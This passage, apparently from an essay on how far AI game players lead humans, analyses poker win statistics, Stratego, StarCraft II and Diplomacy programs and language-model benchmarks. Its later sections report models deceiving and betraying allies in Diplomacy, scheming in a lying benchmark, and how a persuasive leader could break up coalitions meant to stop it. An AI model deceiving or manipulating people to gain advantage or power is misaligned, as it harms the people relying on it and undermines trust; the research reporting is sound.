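Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, simulated a million hands between two copies of a poker program and found a σ of about 13 big blinds. They gave each player 100 big blinds a hand. Libratus's match used 200, which allows bigger swings, and the statistical significance that Brown and Sandholm report implies a σ of about 14. A value of 15 is therefore reasonable, and it gives these results:

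| Hands | Chance that Libratus is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 320 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 84% |
| 28,000 | 95% |
| 120,000 | 99.97% |

The second row covers one four-hour evening, or about 320 hands at the 45 seconds a hand that DeepStack and its opponents together averaged. A specialist who played Libratus for that long would have had a 43 percent chance of finishing ahead. The specialist would have learned almost nothing about which of them was better, though after twenty days there was practically no doubt.

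The answer for the long match depends somewhat on σ. The margin of error in the DeepStack match implies a σ of about 24, perhaps because its opponents varied so much in style and skill. At that value, Libratus would have had a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 120,000 hands, but only a 73 percent chance after 10,000. A player with a smaller edge, winning 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand, would need nearly nine times as many hands as Libratus for the same certainty.

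Individual results from DeepStack's match show how misleading a few thousand hands can be. Three of the eleven professionals who finished were ahead in chips, and one of them, Martin Sturc, had won more than 1,500 big blinds. Moravčík and colleagues then applied AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from a result. It estimates how much every card and every randomised choice by the program helped or hurt each player, and subtracts those effects. After this adjustment, Sturc was probably losing slightly, although the margin of error was too wide to be sure. The method cut the standard deviation by 85 percent in this match. Without a correction like this, 10,000 hands would be too few to reveal much about Pluribus. If σ was again 15, a player with its win rate would be ahead after that many hands only about 63 percent of the time.

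The calculation also depends on a rule that is easy to miss. In the DeepStack and Libratus matches, both players started every hand with a fresh stack of 200 big blinds, so nobody could go broke. Suppose instead that Libratus and a specialist each had one stack of 200 big blinds and played until one of them had lost everything. If we treat the running score as a random walk, Libratus would win with probability

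1 / (1 + e^(−2μB/σ²))

where B is the number of big blinds that each side starts with. For B = 200 the answer is about 57 percent. It rises to 93 percent for B = 2,000, and reaches 99 percent only when each side can afford to lose about 3,500 big blinds. These figures are rough, since play changes when stacks shrink, but they show how much a nearly certain win owed to the right to keep playing after heavy losses. A country in a war for its survival is closer to the player with a single stack.

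### Poker programs and language models since 2022

By 2022 GTO Wizard AI, a program that one company sells as a training tool, was much stronger than the champions of the older computer competitions. It beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion, by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 150,000 hands. Strong professionals win about 50 thousandths per hand against their usual opponents. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) calls it the strongest no-limit hold'em program and uses it to test general language models, which had no special training in poker and no calculators. Each model played 5,000 hands, and the results are adjusted for luck.

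| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (thousandths of a big blind per hand) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | 646 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, lost more money than it would have by folding every hand. Less than three years later, GPT-5.3 lost at about the same rate as the specialists had against Libratus, though the comparison is loose because the opponents were different programs.

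Some of the remaining mistakes were elementary. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its own hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as if they shared a suit. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) suspected that language models have learned the principles of poker but often apply the wrong one. They wrote software that describes the situation and supplies only the expert advice relevant to it. With this help, GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from 132 to 57, with a margin of error of about 20 either way. The improvement required no retraining and no equilibrium program during play. Models released since these tests may well do better.

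Even so, a loss to GTO Wizard AI can understate how weak a player is. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses chips against a perfect opponent, such as calling with a hopeless hand. A frequency mistake is a sound action taken too often or too rarely, like Ann's bluffing with every worthless hand. An equilibrium strategy that never adapts gains only from expected-value mistakes. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 raised only with its best hands, so an alert opponent could have folded whenever it raised.

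A match between two programs can hide the same weakness. Moravčík and colleagues describe two older poker programs that were almost equal when they played each other. A method that searches for flaws, using full knowledge of how a program plays, found ways to win about 4 big blinds per hand from one and about 3.3 from the other. It found no way to win against DeepStack, though a more sophisticated method might have.

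Winning a lot from weak players is also different from being hard to beat. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten language models play poker against one another. Grok 4 won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini but came out ahead against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5.2 won by smaller margins but came out ahead against all nine.

### Stratego

Stratego has hidden information but no dice or cards. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board, and then the players take turns moving one. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranking one usually leaves the board. Whoever captures the enemy flag wins. There are more than 10^33 ways to arrange the pieces, compared with 1,326 possible two-card hands in hold'em, so the methods that worked for poker need far too much computation for Stratego.

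DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego by playing billions of games against itself. It aimed for an equilibrium strategy and did not search ahead during play. According to The Decoder, it won 97 percent of its games against other programs and 42 of 50 against people on the online platform Gravon. Vincent de Boer, a former Stratego world champion, expected it to do very well if it entered a world championship.

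DeepNash did worse against stronger players. According to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, most serious players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash was tested there. Its opponents did not know they were playing a program, or that its strategy would stay the same from game to game, so they had no reason to look for a flaw in it. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

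Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, passed a much harder test. It played twenty games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Niemeijer had time to prepare between games, received a bonus for every win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85 percent. It then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

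Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while training DeepNash would have cost at least $3 million at the same year's prices. Ataraxos also learned from about 160 million practice games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. Its additions include a network that predicts the enemy's hidden pieces from how they have moved. Before each move, the program draws many possible arrangements from these predictions and plays each one forward to compare its options.

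Ataraxos's style surprised the experts. It often put its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and made some bluffs that the experts thought too risky. Opponents found its pieces hard to read. They also said it seemed extraordinarily lucky, because its gambles kept working and it always had the right piece in the right place.

### Does hidden information or chance shrink the edge?

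Stratego has no built-in source of luck, yet competent players beat the best more often than they do in chess. Sokota and colleagues explain that strong play requires a lot of randomness. A champion who always hid the flag in the same corner would soon lose to everyone, so a champion has to vary the arrangement, and sometimes an opponent guesses right. Hidden information thus brings luck into the game through the players' own random choices. In rock-paper-scissors, skill stops mattering, because anyone who chooses at random has an even chance against even the cleverest opponent.

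In poker, both the cards and the players' randomised choices add noise. In a simulation by Burch and colleagues, the spread of results was 26 chips per hand. It fell to 21 when they corrected for the luck of the deal, to 16 when they also averaged over other hands that one player could have held, and to 8 when they also allowed for that player's random choices. Both sources evidently matter, but these steps don't separate them exactly, because the method estimated the value of the cards only crudely and so missed some of the luck in the deal.

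Stratego has far more hidden information than poker, but Ataraxos had a much larger edge in one game than Libratus had in one evening. Libratus would have needed about 11,000 hands, or roughly 140 hours at DeepStack's pace, to have an 85 percent chance of being ahead. The amount of hidden information therefore cannot explain why the edge in poker is so small. A poker hand ends after a few decisions, and the next one starts with new cards. In a long game of Stratego, what a player learns about the opponent's pieces stays useful, and small gains can build up over many moves.

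Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with only 8 pieces a side and more bluffing and risk, supports this explanation. Sokota and colleagues' Barrage program also played Niemeijer, winning 31 of fifty games, drawing 5 and losing 14, a score of 67 percent. He had already played fifty games against a simpler version of the program, which gave him some practice against its style. Even so, the drop from 85 percent suggests that a superhuman player's edge shrinks when there are fewer moves to use it in.

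There is also room above the best humans in other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports superhuman play at Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports scores of 189–67 and 32–18, or 74 and 64 percent, against the two strongest human players of Generals.io, an online strategy game. By Elo's formula, these are leads of about 180 and 100 points, while Ataraxos's 85 percent in Stratego is a lead of about 300. The best chess programs lead people by far more, perhaps 800 points.

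Randomness probably accounts for part of that difference, but the programs may also be further from perfect play. Ataraxos became stronger when it searched more deeply, and Sokota and colleagues list several ways to improve it. Nobody knows how a perfect Stratego player would score against Niemeijer.

All these games have fixed rules that programmers can reproduce exactly, so a computer can play millions of games of Stratego and determine the winner of each with certainty. Sokota and colleagues therefore say that their approach puts AI within reach for problems that people can simulate quickly and accurately. Wars and negotiations also involve bluff and hidden information, but no existing simulator reproduces either nearly as accurately.

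## StarCraft II and the difference between better plans and faster hands

In chess, poker and Stratego, nothing happens while a player thinks. In StarCraft II, a science-fiction war video game, both sides act continuously, so a player who decides slowly loses ground, even if the decision is good.

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player who spends heavily on the economy early will have a larger army later, but a weakly defended base until then. Players see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they must send scouts to learn what the enemy is making. No type of army beats all the others, and a player who guesses wrong about the enemy's choice may lose to a weaker opponent. The game ends when one side has no buildings left.

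Players call running the economy "macro" and controlling single units in battle "micro". A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible choices at each step at about 10^26. The program it describes, DeepMind's AlphaStar, was the first to reach the top league of human players.

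### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar is a neural network. It receives a list of the units it can see and their condition, and it outputs an order, a target and when it will next look at the game. It first learned by imitation, predicting the next human action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. From imitation alone, it ranked above 84 percent of human players.

The human games mattered because trial and error alone would almost never find a good strategy. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground troops will at first use aircraft badly, lose, and go back to ground troops. DeepMind therefore penalised AlphaStar throughout its training for straying far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following a plan taken from a human game.

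After the imitation stage, the agents practised against other agents. An agent that plays only against its latest self can keep cycling through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To avoid this, DeepMind trained a league of twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three "races", or types of army. In each group of four, one main agent tried to beat every opponent. Another played only the main agents and searched for their weaknesses. The other two searched for strategies that would beat the whole league.

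The league also kept frozen copies of earlier agents, and had created almost 900 players after 44 days. A main agent played half of its games against these copies, and met each one with a probability proportional to (1 − p)^k, where p is the main agent's probability of beating it and k is a positive constant. Most of these games were therefore against the hardest opponents, and none were against those it always beat. Vinyals and colleagues found about three million cycles in the league in which A usually beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, which suggests that the main agents had become hard to exploit.

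### Ten wins, one loss and a ladder

| Date | Opponent | Conditions for AlphaStar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | TLO, a professional | saw all visible parts of the map at once, loose limit on actions | won 5–0 |
| December 2018 | MaNa, a stronger professional | the same | won 5–0 |
| January 2019 | MaNa | had to move a camera to see the map | lost the only game |
| Summer 2019 | players on the European online ladder | camera, stricter limit on actions | ranked above 99.8% of players |

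The early matches used a preliminary AlphaStar that could play only one race on one map. TLO was not playing his usual race, but MaNa was. DeepMind's announcement of the wins, *AlphaStar* (2019), ranks MaNa among the ten strongest players of that race. Each game was against a different agent, so neither man could learn from one game how to beat the next opponent. Five wins are also weaker evidence of a large advantage than they may seem, because a program with a 55 percent chance of winning each game would win five in a row about one time in twenty.

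In the live game in January, MaNa beat an AlphaStar army made up mostly of Stalkers. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), he did it with careful scouting and a powerful force of Immortals. Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, adds in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) that MaNa had found a way to make the program handle its units senselessly. But he mainly blames the program's loss on the new camera and only seven days of training. Agents with that much training had lost 94 percent of their practice games to the ones that beat MaNa in December.

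The ladder is Blizzard's online ranking system, which pairs players of similar strength. AlphaStar played on it anonymously, with all three races, against people who had agreed to the possibility of facing it. Its final ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. On average, these put it in the top 0.15 percent of about 90,000 active European players, so about 135 people ranked higher. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not measure how AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for flaws. DeepNash's games of Stratego on Gravon had the same limitation.

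### What the action counts left out

DeepMind reported after the first matches that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar's reaction time averaged 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, it added that TLO's figure was high because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

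Average action rates over a whole game don't show what the actions were for. Korzekwa found that in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving any orders. AlphaStar reached its peak during the battle that probably won it the game, as it picked off the most vulnerable enemy units, lifted others off the ground and kept its own units out of danger without a misplaced click.

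In the fifteen professional games Korzekwa looked at, players mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and none was clearly above 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its wins against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but he warned that he was not an expert at the game and had judged by eye which actions were part of combat.

Another critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, measured even faster bursts of more than 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time, according to the summary in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*. Boing Boing quotes his theory of the cause, which is a guess about what happened inside DeepMind. Human players click far more than they need to, and AlphaStar may have learned to do the same by imitating them. DeepMind would then have had to loosen the speed limit to let it play at all, and AlphaStar could have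 used the extra actions in combat.

Speed alone cannot explain AlphaStar's success. Vinyals and colleagues point out that older programs could take tens of thousands of actions per minute, yet had not beaten even strong amateurs. AlphaStar needed a sound economy and a sensible army before its control of individual units could decide a game.

For the ladder test, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera and capped it at 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) explains that camera movements counted toward the cap, and that one action could count as up to three on the game's own counter. In theory that permitted almost 800 actions per minute, but in the replays Korzekwa checked, the peaks were around 380 and did not come in combat. TLO, who had advised on the limits and was an author of the paper, said the program's control was precise but not beyond what a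 human could theoretically do.

AlphaStar went from ten straight wins to roughly the level of a professional, but the drop doesn't measure how much its speed had helped, because DeepMind changed the camera, the number of races, the maps and the training as well as the cap on how fast the program could act. Vinyals and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a separate experiment, where they trained simplified versions under different caps. A much lower cap made the program considerably weaker. Surprisingly, a higher cap also made it weaker, possibly because it spent its training on refining battle tactics and learned fewer strategies. This second result is about how programs learn, since a player who already had good strategies could ignore the extra speed and be no worse off.

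Canaan and colleagues (2019) doubt that any game allows a fair comparison between programs and people. They argue that "human-level" would be meaningless unless the program were human, or very nearly so, in body, mind and social setting. But fairness matters less in predicting who would win a conflict, because a hostile system would have no reason to slow itself down.

### Whether speed is headroom

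Grace counts speed as a source of headroom where thinking time limits performance. StarCraft II clearly rewards speed, but it is less clear whether people are slow at it because they think slowly or because they move their hands slowly.

Korzekwa treats AlphaStar's speed as the less interesting kind of advantage, because everyone already knew computers were fast. In the LessWrong discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a player replied that people can click on spots chosen in advance quickly enough to control units one by one. They are slower in a real game because they have to work out where to click, not because of their hands. If that is right, AlphaStar's bursts were mostly fast thinking and fit Grace's description. Some of the advantage was still physical, because AlphaStar sent exact coordinates to the game and never had to move a mouse.

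Speed should count as headroom wherever the contest rewards it, but its value depends on how fast events move. A fighter pilot has fractions of a second to respond to an enemy drone, while a general has weeks to plan a campaign, and finishing the plan sooner doesn't make the army march faster. Grace makes a similar distinction when she compares AI agents with people who use AI as a tool. Consulting a tool takes little time in a large, one-off task, so people could do nearly as well as agents there. But she expects agents to keep a substantial advantage in strategic situations that change rapidly.

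In a slower contest, a fast thinker can still use the extra time to think more. Longer games helped people against Leela, which shows how valuable time can be. But more thought helps only until the player reaches the ceiling or nobody can predict what comes next. AlphaStar's bursts in combat fit Sotala's picture of an AI that wins by reacting faster, and they didn't require it to forecast the whole game.

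### A small margin, and two explanations

Blizzard's rating system gives a player who is D points ahead a winning chance of about

Φ(D / 568)

with Φ as in the earlier model of skill and luck. TLO's own rating was about 6,336. By this formula AlphaStar would have had a 46 percent chance against him with its best race and only 19 percent with its worst. To lead the best human by as much as chess engines do, taking their lead as 800 Elo points, it would have needed a rating about 1,300 points above that person's. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* fairly says that it beat all but the very best.

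DeepMind had earlier estimated ratings of about 7,000 for its agents, including the one that lost to MaNa. Those estimates came from an internal leaderboard and, like the ratings of chess engines, may not match the human scale. Korzekwa (2020) dated superhuman play to 2018 but noted the dispute over speed. That date fits, at most, the version with loose limits.

The margin may have been small because the ceiling on performance is low. Even a perfect player must sometimes guess what an unseen enemy is building, and will sometimes guess wrong. The cap on actions, which chess engines don't face, lowers the ceiling further by limiting how well a player can carry out even the best plan.

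It may also have been small because DeepMind stopped while AlphaStar was still getting better, and the evidence for this is stronger. AlphaStar was in the top 0.5 percent after 27 days in the league and the top 0.15 percent after 44. In its ladder games, it also made mistakes that skilled people almost never make. Korzekwa describes it walling itself into its own base, crowding its units into a dangerous bottleneck and sticking with tactics that were failing. These mistakes show that it was well short of the best possible play. A later program can go well beyond an earlier one, as Ataraxos did with DeepNash in Stratego. In StarCraft II itself, Wang and colleagues reported in 2021 that another league-trained program, StarCraft Commander, had beaten top professionals in a live event, but wins at one event do not show how far ahead it was.

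### Language models as generals and programmers

Most later work has used language models, which are usually too slow to control an army directly. One solution is to avoid the need for speed. TextStarCraft II, a 2024 version that describes the game in words, removes control of individual units. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a test of high-level strategy. *Orak* (2025), a set of tests on video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model generates its response.

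The usual opponents are the game's built-in players, which have ten levels of difficulty, the top three of which cheat. According to *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), most early language models could beat the fifth level. In 2019 DeepMind judged the seventh level, the strongest that doesn't cheat, to be about as good as a human in the gold league, far below a professional.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between two models. GPT-6 Astra set goals about once a minute, and a faster model chose an action from a list in less than half a second. Together they won all four games against fair opponents, two of them at the seventh level, and lost one to an opponent with extra vision. An earlier version with only the fast model failed to beat a second-level opponent in twenty minutes, because it kept buying whatever it could afford and never saved enough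 to build a second base. The team also made other improvements between the two versions, so the planner may not account for all of the gain. The pair still fought poorly, winning only 7 of 105 small battles with no economy to run.

Language models can also plan before the game. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had models write StarCraft II programs that then played without the model's help. At the hardest cheating level, three programs by GPT-6 Astra played 16 games each and won 16, 5 and 12. The programs that Claude Fable 5 wrote for that level won no games.

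Built-in players are easier opponents than the best human-written programs. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model an hour to write a program for the older game StarCraft: Brood War. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best overall but won only 7 percent of their games against three of the top human-written ones. An hour is very little time for the task, and none of these tests included a human player.

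## Diplomacy and the limits that other players set

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe just before the First World War. It is the closest to politics of the games that programs have played against strong humans. Seven players each run one of the great powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and as many armies and fleets. A player who gains 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

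Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and no rule makes them keep their promises. Then everyone writes down orders, which all take effect at once. The game has no dice. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a unit fails unless another unit supports it, and the supporting unit may belong to another player. A power with three or four units can therefore make little progress without help from a neighbour, even though only one player can win.

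Outright wins are uncommon. Most games end by agreement or at a set date, and a common scoring rule then gives player i a share of

C_i² / Σ C_j²

where C_i is the number of centres that player i holds and the sum runs over all the players. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or 14.3 percent. A player with 10 centres, facing six others with 4 each, would score 51 percent.

### Why equilibrium play stops being safe

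When two players compete for a fixed prize, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, because the opponent's mistakes can only help it. With three players it can lose, because one rival's mistake may help the other rival, and the two rivals can act together.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl divide 100 chips by majority vote. If someone proposes 60 for Ann and 20 each for Ben and Carl, those two do better by voting for 50 each and nothing for Ann. Ann can then win Carl back by offering him 60 and keeping 40. For any division, some pair would gain by replacing it. However well Ann calculates, no strategy guarantees her any chips, because the other two can always outvote her unless one of them wants her as a partner.

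A game may also have several equilibria whose strategies don't work together. Everyone can drive on the left or everyone can drive on the right, but a driver who has perfected driving on the left is a danger where everyone else drives on the right. In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it matches the ally's move exactly, so allies need to share habits about who attacks and who supports.

This can defeat a program that has learned only by playing against itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. They used "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players send no messages and can signal only through their moves. In a version with just France and Austria, DORA scored 78 percent against leading human players after an adjustment for luck, even though the humans could practise against it first. In the seven-player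 version, however, one copy of DORA played against six copies of SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games, and scored 11 percent, less than an equal share of about 14 percent.

One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 percent, so DORA had not simply failed to learn the larger game. When a second DORA was trained from a different random start, each version scored between 3 and 8 percent against six copies of the other. Each had apparently learned to play in a way that worked well with copies of itself but badly with other players.

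The poker program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables after learning only by playing against itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that this approach may have worked because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

### Staying close to human play

The remedy was to penalise a program for straying from what people do. Let τ(a) be the probability that a human player would choose the set of orders a, estimated from records of human games, and let Q(a) be the score the program expects from a. The method predicts that a player will choose a with a probability proportional to

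τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

The smaller λ is, the further the prediction moves from human habit towards whatever scores best. Suppose people choose option A nine times out of ten and option B once, and B is worth 10 percentage points more of the final score. With λ = 0.1, the predicted chance of B rises from 10 to 23 percent. With λ = 0.01, it rises to above 99.9 percent.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the penalty into the training of a program called Diplodocus. They tested it in a 200-game tournament without messages, where each game had one program and six players from a pool of 62 people. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 percent and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd.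 The best-ranked human averaged 25 percent, and the margins of error were several points wide, so the tournament did not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

Three expert players later judged the programs' moves without knowing which was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of it as the one they would most like as an ally.

### How Cicero decides what to do and what to write

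Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, added conversation with the other players. It learned from about 125,000 online games, 40,000 of which included messages, and combined a planning program with a language model that was small by later standards.

1. It predicts what the other players will do. For each one, it estimates what a person would order after that conversation in that position, and then corrects the estimate with the formula above. Cicero has no separate lie detector for this step. If a promise runs against a player's interests, the correction makes Cicero expect the player to break it.

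2. It chooses its own orders as the best reply to those predictions, with a mild preference for moves a human would make after saying what it has said.

3. It settles on a plan for each conversation, consisting of its own intended orders and some for the recipient. From the orders the recipient might plausibly give, it picks the ones that help Cicero most.

4. The language model writes a message to fit the plan. Meta had labelled the human messages in its training data with the orders they implied, so the model had learned to turn orders into sentences. If Cicero is playing Italy, a plan to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help might become "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

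5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan, or would lower Cicero's expected score by giving away too much.

Cicero repeats this whenever it sends or receives a message, and when the time runs out it plays its latest plan. In one example, Cicero played France, proposed to England that they stop fighting, and planned differently depending on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85 percent chance that England would retreat and began to withdraw. When England was hostile, Cicero estimated about a 90 percent chance of an attack and stayed where it was. When England demanded that Cicero abandon two positions, Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept its armies in place.

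Because Cicero writes from its actual plan, its messages are mostly honest when it sends them. It can still change its mind afterwards.

### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022 without telling the other players that it was a program. Negotiations lasted five minutes a turn, and games stopped at the end of 1908, the eighth year on the game's calendar. Over 40 games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, and its opponents' was 12.4 percent. It finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

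Comparing Cicero with its opponents' average slightly overstates how well it did, because every point it won came out of their scores. Its score was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3 percent.

Cicero scored about the same as Diplodocus, which exchanged no messages with its human opponents. The two programs faced different people under different conditions, but the similarity suggests that Cicero's success may have had little to do with talking.

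*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much Cicero's messages help it. In the first experiment, seven copies of Cicero played one another in 180 games. Three copies in each game could send messages, while the other four stayed silent. In some games the messages were normal, in some they carried only content about moves, and in the rest they were random lines from old games. The most useful kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random lines, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of one program may already predict one another well from the board, so the experiment cannot show how much Cicero's messages helped in games with people.

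Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four humans each and filled the other seats with copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them, which they take as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. But Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally good, it would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more about 1 percent of the time. The result is good evidence that Cicero was better than this group of players, but not that it "nearly always" beats people.

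To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their planned orders before negotiating. If a player then followed a suggestion that was not in the original plan, the suggestion counted as successful. Software compared messages with orders to find successful suggestions and broken commitments.

| | Sent by Cicero | Sent by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions to humans that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
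| Suggestions to Cicero that succeeded | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Messages to humans that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that human recipients thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people, and they broke commitments about twice as often. The figures for broken commitments are weak, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. The persuasion figures are more reliable, because about 80 percent of the flagged cases were correct.

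The persuasion gap may partly reflect distrust rather than poor arguments. These players knew that programs were taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero. By their own labels, they lied in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2 percent of their messages to other people. Cicero may have been more persuasive in Meta's league, where nobody knew a program was playing.

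Cicero beat most people mainly through better tactics. It predicted their moves well and chose good moves in response, and its conversation was good enough not to hurt its chances.

### Language models at the table

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tested language models in Diplomacy without building a larger program around them. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), an early test, set a low bar by first checking whether models such as GPT-4o and o1 could make progress while the other powers stood still. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presented software that lets any language model play the full game, including messages, without special training. Larger models did best, though results varied widely between matches.

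Special training still helped. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained further on Diplomacy without messages. One copy averaged a score of 23 percent against six copies of an opposing program, across a group of opponents that included Cicero. All the programs played without their planning step to save time, so Cicero was weaker than usual.

The technology company Every had language models play all seven powers and negotiate freely, partly to find out whether they would lie. It tried 18 models, according to the makers' summary in Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy*. OpenAI's o3 won by deceiving and betraying its allies, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. Cicero had done well while staying largely honest, so a model can score well without much deceit, but one that will never break an alliance has fewer options than rivals that will.

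In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published results from a related game, Blood on the Clocktower, in which a small evil team whose members know one another tries to mislead a larger good team whose members don't know whom to trust. Patel (2026) reports in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* that models can now carry out inventive secret schemes together but are still limited at planning over long stretches. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* that GPT-6 Astra finished 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 after 386 games. By Elo's formula, that lead gives an expected score of 92 percent.

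Language models, then, differ a lot in how well they bluff and conspire. All the players were models, so it is unclear where people would rank. The game also has only two sides, so no third party can step in against whichever is winning.

### Does a coalition cap the edge?

Bakhtin and colleagues explain that experienced Diplomacy players often draw because they coordinate to stop anyone from reaching the 18 centres needed to win. A leader with 10 centres has about 10 units, while the other players have about 24 between them. If rivals reliably unite in this way, greater skill will help a player only until the others notice the threat. Tactics could then improve well beyond human ability with very little effect on results.

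The scores at first seem to support this. If we treat a share of the score as a chance of winning, Cicero was about twice as likely to win as each of its opponents, a lead of roughly 130 Elo points. DORA's 78 percent in the two-player game is a lead of about 220 points. Its opponents were all leading players, whereas Cicero faced a mixed field. Both leads are far smaller than those of the best chess programs.

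But Cicero never faced six people who had all recognised it as the strongest player and could combine against it. Its opponents in the league didn't know that they were playing a strong program. The games ended after eight in-game years, and the scoring rewarded a lead even if the leader never took the last few centres, where resistance should be strongest. Some players in earlier games without messages told Meta that they had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it, but they often couldn't. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people usually could identify Cicero, but it held four of the seven seats on average, so they could not outnumber it.

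Cicero was also well short of the best possible play. Bakhtin and colleagues say it evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn and did not model how they might affect a relationship later in the game. It could not work out when to ask a question or reveal a secret. It was worse than people at persuasion, at least when the other players knew it was an AI. Someone in its own league ranked above it, so its 25.8 percent score is a poor estimate of any upper limit.

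The penalty for unusual play probably explains less of the shortfall than one might expect. When Cicero chose its own orders, the penalty's weight, λ, was only 0.003. If people were nine times as likely to choose A as B, Cicero would still choose B if it expected B to earn over about 0.7 percentage points more of the final score than A. Human play had more influence on how Cicero predicted other players and how it learned to value positions. Because Cicero never practised against strange strategies, it may not have learned what they were worth.

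Cicero's own weaknesses therefore explain its modest lead better than a limit that no player could pass does. Other players can still limit a leader, but only if they recognise the threat in time, trust one another and accept losses that mainly benefit someone else. They have to act early, because a leader with 17 centres is already as strong as all the rest combined. A player much more persuasive than Cicero could delay a coalition by making another power look more dangerous, or break one up by offering a member a better deal, as Ann did with Carl.

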